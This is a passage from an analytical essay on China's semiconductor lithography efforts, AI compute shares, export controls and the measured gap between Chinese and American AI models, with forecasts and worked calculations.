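| EUV industry, late | EUV LLC, 1997, to TSMC's 5 nm, 2020 | 23 | Huawei's larger effort, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV machines, early | ASML's demonstration machines, 2008, to TSMC's 5 nm, 2020 | 12 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
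| EUV machines, late | ASML's demonstration machines, 2006, to TSMC's 5 nm, 2020 | 14 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The dates for DUV cluster around 2035, and those for EUV run from the late 2030s into the 2040s. These ranges show how much the dates depend on the chosen starting point, not how likely each date is. AI Futures Project presents them as a baseline to adjust.

Comparing particular machines is more convincing than comparing industries, because SMEE in 2002 had little in common with Nikon in 1988, which already led the world market. The machine comparison at least starts from something China has apparently built.

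However, matching the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's demonstration machines looks generous, because those machines printed wafers at research centres and the Chinese one has only made light. ASML told Reuters that it had its first working EUV prototype in 2001, which was 19 years before 5 nm production. The same gap would put Chinese 5 nm production in 2044.

Counting only how long ASML took also leaves out the chance that a challenger never finishes, because ASML succeeded. Nikon was preparing to ship its first EUV machines in 2007, so the same method would have predicted 5 nm production on Nikon scanners by about 2021. Nikon gave up in 2011.

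For DUV, the method is probably biased in the other direction. Inadequate immersion scanners were only part of the reason ASML's customers took until 2018 to reach 7 nm. They moved through the nodes one at a time, and each node also needed new transistors, materials and designs. SMIC has already learned to make 7 nm chips on ASML's scanners, so a Chinese toolmaker only has to supply a good enough machine. The eight-year gap to the NXT:1980Di is therefore a better guide than the 11-year gap to TSMC's production.

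### Did the July news refute the forecast?

Aishengna has at most placed a few machines in fabs for testing. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the company's machines as evidence against a forecast made barely a month earlier, but that forecast is about large-scale use for 7 nm chips.

Low, Turner and Dean do not seem to have replied publicly. They had already accounted for Yuliangsheng's plan to begin mass production in 2027, and expected its machine to resemble the NXT:1950i of 2009. If a machine of that standard has arrived in 2026 instead, China is a year ahead of their schedule. At ASML's rate of progress, it would reach the level of the NXT:1980Di six years later, in 2032, and 7 nm production after nine, in 2035. That would move the machine-based range from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035.

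The planned numbers of machines are less of an obstacle than they seem. Suppose the 20 scanners planned for 2027 each expose 100 wafers an hour, work 60% of the time, and need 40 exposures for a 7 nm wafer. Together they could print

20 × 100 × 8,760 × 0.6 / 40 = 263,000 wafers a year,

or about 22,000 a month. *Nikkei* put China's entire advanced output in February 2026 at less than that. A real refutation would thus not require hundreds of scanners. It would require SMIC to print the finest layers of 7 nm chips on Aishengna's machines before about 2030, at a yield that justified repeat orders.

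Chinese scanners could also help China make more AI chips years before it passes AI Futures Project's milestone. If 20 of them worked half as fast as ASML's and took over the undemanding layers, SMIC could free ten ASML scanners for its most advanced chips. Export licences for particular fabs might prevent SMIC from moving scanners between fabs, but not from reassigning those already in the right fab.

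Other forecasts sound more optimistic largely because they refer to earlier milestones. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects China to have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* reports a UBS analyst's view and predicts that China will build immersion scanners in quantity within two to five years. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, so putting the UBS comparison into the formula with a 2026 start gives 2037 to 2040 for 7 nm, which is later than the forecast it appears to contradict.

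In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and several chief executives in the Chinese chip industry called for trial operation of an entirely domestic 7 nm production line under the five-year plan that runs to 2030. That target is close to the early end of AI Futures Project's range. They also described China's equipment industry as "small, fragmented, and weak". Large-scale production would come some years after a trial line.

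### Reasons to expect faster progress

China knows which approach works, so it can skip some of ASML's experiments. ASML, for example, tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV plasma before it changed to tin. China can also take apart the ASML scanners it already owns, and hackers from China have repeatedly broken into ASML and related institutions.

Former ASML staff are probably more useful to a rival than documents. The people who spoke to Reuters said that reverse-engineering EUV would have been nearly impossible without such staff. In 2019, China began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts abroad, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. In a 2021 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, seven industry experts rated skilled people as the most important input for Chinese equipment makers, about equal to money, blueprints and access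 to foreign machines combined. SMIC is a precedent, since its rise owed much to Liang Mong Song, who brought engineers with him after working at TSMC and Samsung.

A Chinese effort to rival ASML is unlikely to run out of money. The third round of China's national chip fund has about $48 billion, roughly nine years of ASML's research spending at the 2025 rate. The fund also has to cover other kinds of equipment, but lithography is an explicit priority. Chinese suppliers also know that the government will want their parts if the parts work, whereas ASML's suppliers could not be sure that EUV would ever be profitable.

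China's equipment quota does not guarantee **captive customers** for the new scanners, although James thinks it does. Since the end of 2025, fabs have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. They can meet this quota with etching and deposition tools and still order their scanners from ASML. In 2025 the domestic share was above 40% for those tools and only 18% for lithography, mostly in machines for older chips and packaging. A ban on ASML's sales would create more customers for the new scanners than the quota does.

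AI could shorten some of the work. An EUV scanner contains millions of lines of software, and better simulations could replace some physical experiments. The gain is limited by whatever AI cannot speed up, such as polishing mirrors or running thousands of wafers to find out why a machine drifts. Suppose 30% of a 12-year programme is software and design, and AI makes this part five times faster. The programme then takes

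12 × (0.7 + 0.3 / 5) = 9.1 years.

Even if AI did that part instantly, 8.4 years would remain. Automated laboratories might shorten the physical part too, which would change the result much more.

Together, these advantages could plausibly cut a third from the 12 years ASML took to get from a demonstration machine to 5 nm production. Starting in 2025, China would then finish in 2033. To finish by 2030, it would need to do the work in five years, less than half the time ASML took with help from the world's best suppliers and chipmakers.

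### Reasons to expect slower progress

The optics are the weakest part of the Shenzhen machine, according to Reuters' sources. If each of the ten mirrors reflected 60% of the light instead of 70%, the light source would have to be nearly five times as powerful. The mirrors' surfaces must also be almost perfectly accurate, or the image blurs. Zeiss takes months to make each mirror, so a new manufacturer learns slowly from its mistakes.

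**Overlay** may prove the harder problem for immersion scanners. In December 2025 SMEE won a Chinese government contract for a dry scanner with a specified overlay of 15 nanometres, about nine times the error of ASML's NXT:1980i. Aishengna's machine is surely more accurate, but multi-patterning requires very precise overlay. If each exposure were off by 3 nanometres, two exposures in the same layer would typically be misaligned by 4.2 nanometres, about a third of a 13-nanometre gap.

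A scanner also needs other products that China can't yet make well. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) goes through them:

| Product | Leading suppliers | Position of Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that coat and develop wafers | Tokyo Electron, about 90% of the market | Kingsemi has reached 28 nm and is aiming for 14 nm |
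| Resist for immersion scanners | Four Japanese firms dominate | Under 1% of the market |
| 193-nanometre lasers | Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent | RSLaser has a prototype for 90 nm and 65 nm machines |

If China lacks even one product, its whole production line still depends on imports. RSLaser's prototype laser fires 4,000 times a second, compared with about 6,000 for the laser in a modern immersion scanner. Chinese firms have barely begun research on EUV resist.

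Chinese chipmakers may also be less able to help than ASML's partners were. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was about 15 times SMIC's in 2024. When a test wafer fails, engineers have to work out whether the scanner or another step caused the fault, which is harder in a fab whose yields are already low. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the *Financial Times* that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to switch on a domestic scanner in its fab. SMIC's tests of domestic scanners since 2025 suggest this has begun to change, though it is not publicly known whether the machines print real products or only test wafers.

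China faces more serious obstacles in EUV than in immersion lithography, where it already has a machine to improve and a chipmaker that knows how to use it. It may well have a 7 nm-capable immersion scanner in volume use by 2032 or 2033, but an EUV scanner in volume use before 2035 would be surprising.

### Challengers in Japan and the United States

**Nikon** is the only other company with an established immersion business. It sold 11 immersion scanners in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next. ASML ships 130 a year, so Nikon's 11 would be about 8% of the market. The 98.7% share usually given for ASML may therefore refer to sales value or a different period. Nikon plans to deliver a new immersion prototype to a major chipmaker by 2027. This would be a good time to return because ASML is sold out, but Nikon has no EUV product.

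**Canon** uses a different method, nanoimprint lithography, which presses a mould into liquid resist and hardens the resist with ultraviolet light. The machine needs no projection lens and can print patterns as fine as those on the mould. Canon put one on sale in 2023, which it said could print lines 14 nanometres wide, and shipped one to a research consortium in Texas in 2024. Because the mould touches the wafer, as the mask did in the contact aligners of the 1960s, a trapped particle can damage the mould, which then repeats the defect in every field it prints. Memory makers tolerate this better than processor makers because they can build in spare cells. Nanoimprint is a poor fit for AI accelerators, which have very large dies.

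The American start-up **xLight** wants to replace only ASML's light source. It would accelerate electrons to nearly the speed of light and send them past rows of magnets to make them emit EUV light. xLight says in a presentation that it is building prototypes, and its roadmap runs to 2030. One underground accelerator would supply both low-NA and High-NA scanners in the fab above it. ASML would still make those scanners, so xLight's success would threaten ASML's light-source business in San Diego more than its monopoly. Tsinghua University in Beijing is studying another accelerator source, a ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference, and has reportedly received money for a test site.

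**Substrate**, also American, is the only one of the four trying to replace the whole EUV scanner. Its machine prints with X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV and so can in principle print finer lines. But X-ray photons also carry more energy, which makes ragged edges an even bigger problem at the same dose. Substrate has published images of fine printed patterns. To rival ASML, it would still have to make working chips, align dozens of layers and persuade a chipmaker to trust its machine with real products.

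## How much of a chip lead becomes a lead in AI

Huawei's best accelerators are three to four years behind Nvidia's, and its output in 2026 is under 4% of Nvidia's. But the best Chinese AI models are only about half a year behind the best American ones. A lead in chips produces a smaller lead in models because a follower can adopt better methods, concentrate its chips on a few projects, copy from the leader and obtain the leader's chips. The leading country keeps much more of its advantage in how many copies of a model it can run.

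### From chips to compute to models

A developer trains a model by running one very long calculation on many chips at once. The size of that calculation is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × time.

With 100,000 H100s at 989 teraflops each, 40% of the peak and 90 days, this comes to 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

A lead in AI depends on training methods as well as chips. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a third of the operations, each of its chips does the work of three. Researchers therefore often compare "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

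A country's total compute limits a single model less than one might expect. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) describes a training run of about two months on 2,048 Nvidia chips. The largest runs are now far bigger, but Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute still doesn't go to the leading labs. A country with few chips can give a large share of them to its best developers, which leaves fewer for everyone else who wants to use AI.

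### Who has the compute

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and Europe has less than China.

| Estimate | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | – |
| MUFG, 2025–26 | 75% | 15% | under 5% |
| Europe 2031, by electrical power | – | about 11% | about 5% (assumed for 2031) |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and includes the chips that China makes itself. The chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) also cites Epoch AI, and its figures for the United States and China match those in the older sample of AI supercomputers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, takes China's share from Epoch AI's database of chip owners. Counting by power favours a country whose chips are less efficient.

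That database leaves out smuggled chips, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains. A separate estimate puts them at roughly 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's, which implies that China had about 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. A Chinese share of around 10% is therefore reasonable with or without the smuggled chips.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 71% of the world's AI compute, including some located in Europe. European users can rent these chips, but their American owners decide how to use them.

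These are shares of a rapidly growing total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and says it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country has to more than triple its compute every year to keep its share.

### How many months behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures how many months a Chinese model is behind by looking up when an American model first reached the same score. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

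The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the tests itself. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers on nine tests of hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI uses item response theory to combine the results. This method, also used for school exams, estimates task difficulty and test-taker ability together. A difference of 400 points on CAISI's scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model scoring 400 points higher would solve ten out of eleven.

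| Estimate | Chinese models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All since 2023 | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 overall, 4 in hacking |

CAISI gives the gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro directly. The figures for GLM-5.2 are the times since the releases of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the American models that CAISI judged similar to it.

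The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the test. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 42% and 78%. CAISI has never published PortBench, so no developer can have trained on it. Some of the other tests have also become too easy to separate the best models. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap, which is hard to interpret for these reasons and can't be converted into months without a growth rate.

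The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, starting a new argument about how far China trails the United States in AI. The model beat the best American ones in a test of web-page design and coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks and quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated the gap at no less than four months, and probably six.

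The longer estimate is more convincing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, found Kimi K3 well below the best American models at hacking. The British institute had earlier estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

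Even a correct estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models soon goes out of date. The gap is smallest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, and it grows with each American release until the next strong Chinese model. These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test. American labs use stronger models internally before releasing them, so the lead inside the labs is probably longer.

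### A tenth of the compute, a year behind

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a follower can keep improving without overtaking the leader. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, training a model of a given quality costs less. More developers can then afford that quality (the "access effect"), and every developer gets a better model for the same money (the "performance effect"). Developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, while older capabilities spread to others.

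Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today. Performance per dollar has been growing by 49% a year, and methods become roughly three times as efficient each year, according to an older Epoch AI estimate. Together, these trends cut the cost by a factor of about 4.5 a year (1.49 × 3). The same capability would cost about $22 million after one year, $5 million after two and $1.1 million after three. By then many companies and most governments could afford it, but a leader that still spent $100 million would have 89 times as much effective compute as it does now.

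The formula for turning a performance gap into a time gap, *T* = ln *R* / ln *g*, applies here too. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute (*R* = 10) and effective compute grows tenfold a year (*g* = 10), then

*T* = ln 10 / ln 10 = 1 year.

Tenfold annual growth in effective compute is realistic. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year, and with methods improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 9.9-fold.

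With the actual shares of 72% and 10%, *R* is 7.2 and the expected gap is 10 months, compared with the average of seven months that Epoch AI measured. If Chinese developers put twice as large a share of their country's compute into their best models as American developers do, *R* falls to 3.6 and the expected gap falls to seven months. This match supports the calculation only weakly, because the growth rates are so uncertain.

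The calculation assumes that both sides use equally good methods. If the follower's methods are half a year old, its disadvantage grows from a factor of 10 to 10 × √3 ≈ 17, and the gap grows from 12 months to 15. A follower that learns quickly from the leader avoids this delay.

One can also use the formula to estimate how much foreign chips help China. Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's. If that were the ratio between American and Chinese compute, the expected gap would be 17 months instead of 10. Foreign chips may have shortened the gap by about seven months, though this estimate is rough because Nvidia also sells to the rest of the world.

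### Learning from the leader's models

Published research spreads good methods within months, and researchers who change jobs take unpublished ones with them. Open-weight models spread the capabilities themselves, since a European company with no training cluster can download one and adapt it to its own work. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on average, according to Epoch AI. The difference on Epoch's index was as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so four months can be a noticeable disadvantage. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so at present they do more to help others keep up with China than to help China catch up.

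China gains more from **distillation**, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to give similar ones. This saves much of the trial and error that the leader needed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

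Nobody knows how many months distillation saves. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model. This is plausible because American companies block many hacking requests, which leaves less to copy. But GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, the opposite of what one would expect if this explanation were right.

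Distillation has a limit that chips don't, because a follower that mainly copies can get close to the leader but needs its own research and compute to get ahead.

### Chips that China buys, smuggles and rents

The table compares the main sources of compute for Chinese companies, in H100-equivalents. An H200 counts as one because it has the same peak speed as an H100.

| Source | H100-equivalents |
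|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Legal imports of Nvidia's H20, 2024 to April 2025 | 220,000 |
| Smuggled chips to the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| H200s licensed for ByteDance and Tencent | up to 200,000 |
| All H200-class chips that US rules might allow | up to 1 million |

The smuggling figure comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates it in two ways. One starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reported in indictments and the news, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. The two medians are 530,000 and 700,000. The true total could be far from either, because Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from 10% to 80% of smuggling is detected.

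Trade statistics also suggest this. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This is a large gap, although such differences can have innocent causes.

Legal sales of the H200 have contributed little so far. A US official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, and that most of the chips the two companies are allowed to buy have to stay outside mainland China. These deliveries can hardly have affected the Chinese models of summer 2026, which had already finished training.

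Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and there is no good estimate of the total. One provider, Megaspeed of Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the GPUs it found were of the same types as the missing ones, they would have as much computing power as about 190,000 H100s, nearly as much as all the H20s that China bought. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to use such data centres.

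### American rules on chips for China

| Transaction | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's most advanced chips to China | Banned |
| H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips to China | Case-by-case licence |
| Advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | Licence |
| Data centres anywhere that provide a lot of compute to Chinese companies | Licence |
| Advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Licence, unless the buyer is American-owned |

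The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to refuse nearly all licences for chips like the H200. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced this with case-by-case review. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the seller must show that the total computing performance it exports will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, and that the chips will not go to military users. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could allow exports of up to a million chips.

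How freely BIS grants export licences matters as much as the wording of the rules. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of BIS pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

In May, BIS confirmed that its licence requirements for advanced chips cover subsidiaries of Chinese companies in any country, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). These companies could still rent chips. A rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) closes much of this gap. It took effect on 19 November and applies to a data centre in any country if its customers or their parent companies are headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

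*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has 989 × 16 = 15,824 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or roughly three racks of Nvidia's B300. DeepSeek's 2024 training run would have been well above the threshold.

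Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If the threshold applies to each site separately, a Chinese company could spread its work over many small sites, which is impractical for training a large model but fairly easy for answering users. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt, but an inspector would find it hard to tell whether a company also used the chips that run them to train a language model.

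### Where the one-year rule fails

The formula gives the delay before a follower can train an equally good model, but not how many copies the follower can run. Suppose the leader has a million accelerators for serving users, the follower has 100,000, and each copy of a model needs eight. The leader can run 125,000 copies and the follower 12,500. When the follower trains an equally good model a year later, it still has only a tenth as many chips for running that model.

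Better methods make each copy cheaper, but they do so for both sides. In chips alone, with the world's compute growing 3.3 times a year, the follower needs

ln 10 / ln 3.3 = 1.9 years

to reach the number that the leader has today. A model gap of one year can therefore go with a gap of two years in the work that the models do. Revenue gives a hint of this difference. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Lower prices and free open-weight models account for part of that.

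The formula also assumes that both sides improve at the same rate. This may stop being true as AI does more of the research that improves AI, because a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Suppose this raises the leader's growth from tenfold to thirtyfold a year, while the follower stays at tenfold. The ratio between them then triples each year:

| | Ratio | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
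|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 12 months |
| After one year | 30 | 18 months |
| After two years | 90 | 23 months |

The result is quite different if some of the new methods leak and the follower grows twentyfold a year. At the start, the follower would need nine months to reach the leader's current level, and after two years it would need about 12. Keeping research methods secret could then matter about as much as keeping chips from a rival. Both growth rates are made up, and nobody has measured how much automated research widens the gap between countries.

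In some uses, by contrast, more capability soon stops being useful. Once a system reads licence plates almost perfectly, a better model adds nothing, and the leader's advantage in that task disappears.

### What armed forces need

Most weapons do not need leading-edge chips. Missiles, radars and combat aircraft often use chips designed ten or more years ago, because armed forces value reliability and keep their equipment for decades. China can make many of these chips itself.

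Even a drone that recognises targets needs little compute. If its software uses 30 billion operations per image and examines 30 images a second, it needs 0.9 trillion operations a second. The AI circuits in a modern phone chip perform tens of trillions. SMIC's 7 nm process is more than good enough for this, and a phone-sized die avoids the poor yields of large accelerators.

Large language models are different, because the best ones have a clear advantage at the work an intelligence service or cyber unit might use them for, such as searching intercepted messages or finding and exploiting software flaws. On CAISI's version of a test in which models attack the engine of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57%. The House Homeland Security Committee's report has an annex on Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, and the Chinese military's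 Cyberspace Force.

Export controls do little to constrain a military that wants only a modest number of chips. If it needed 5,000 H100s to run AI models, that would be less than 1% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The controls have more effect on uses that need hundreds of thousands of chips, such as training the next frontier model or running very large cyber operations.

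### What one or two years are worth

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, values a lead mainly for the time it allows for safety. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that withholding chips from China gives democracies a buffer they can use to build powerful AI more carefully. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legal limits on American labs, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

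If the current lead in AI models is seven months and the follower keeps its pace, two or three such waits would use it up. The lead could shrink more slowly, because a follower that relies on distillation also slows down when the leader releases nothing new to copy.

Competition among American companies makes it hard to use the lead to slow down. A company that waits three months may fall behind an American rival long before China overtakes it, which is why Amodei wants rules for all of them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Short delays may also achieve little. Anthropic postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks, and the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

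A lead could also help in bargaining. The leader can offer to supply chips or slow its own progress in return for limits on both sides. But a country that is behind has reason to reject a deal that would keep it behind, especially if it expects to catch up within a year.

Nvidia argues for using the lead in the opposite way, by selling its chips widely. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as the company's chief executive in November. He had long argued that Chinese developers should build on American chips. On this view, if they can't buy those chips, they will write their software for Huawei's, and Huawei will gain the customers and income it needs to improve. This is plausible because it is hard to switch away from CUDA.

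CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei is too far behind to replace Nvidia soon. Three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But the paper overstates the gap when it says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would not reach half of Nvidia's. On Epoch AI's figures for 2026, Huawei would need a thirteenfold increase to reach half of Nvidia's output that year.

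The effect of such sales on the model gap is easy to estimate. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. A million H200s would have increased that by half, which is worth

ln 1.5 / ln 9.9 = 0.18 years, or about two months.

Three million extra chips would gain China about five months in AI. The gain from either one million or three million chips would be smaller if deliveries took a year or more, because American compute would grow in the meantime. China could also run 1.5 times as many copies of its models with one million extra chips, and 2.5 times as many with three million.

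Nvidia's hope that China will depend on its chips also requires China's cooperation. Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed them again in 2025, and it now approves H200 imports case by case. Beijing can let Chinese companies buy enough American chips to train good models while making them buy Huawei's for everything else. Nvidia's argument is stronger for countries without their own chip industry, where buyers must choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

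In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast AI changes society. This is a reason to care less about the lead in models. If a hospital needs five years to reorganise its work around AI, it makes little difference whether its first model was seven months behind the best.

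According to the House Homeland Security Committee, companies across the American economy use Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that the American strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

Adoption still depends on chips, because millions of users need a great deal of compute. It makes the number of chips matter more and the quality of the single best model matter less. This favours the United States, which has seven times China's compute, as long as American companies offer models at prices ordinary users will pay.

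Some uses do not depend on wide adoption. A small team can use a new model to attack computer networks on the day it gets access, and a lab can use one in its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy. Kapoor and colleagues take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it leads to superintelligence. If automated research speeds up the leader as in the thirtyfold example, a gap of a few months could grow to years while most organisations were still learning to use the older models.
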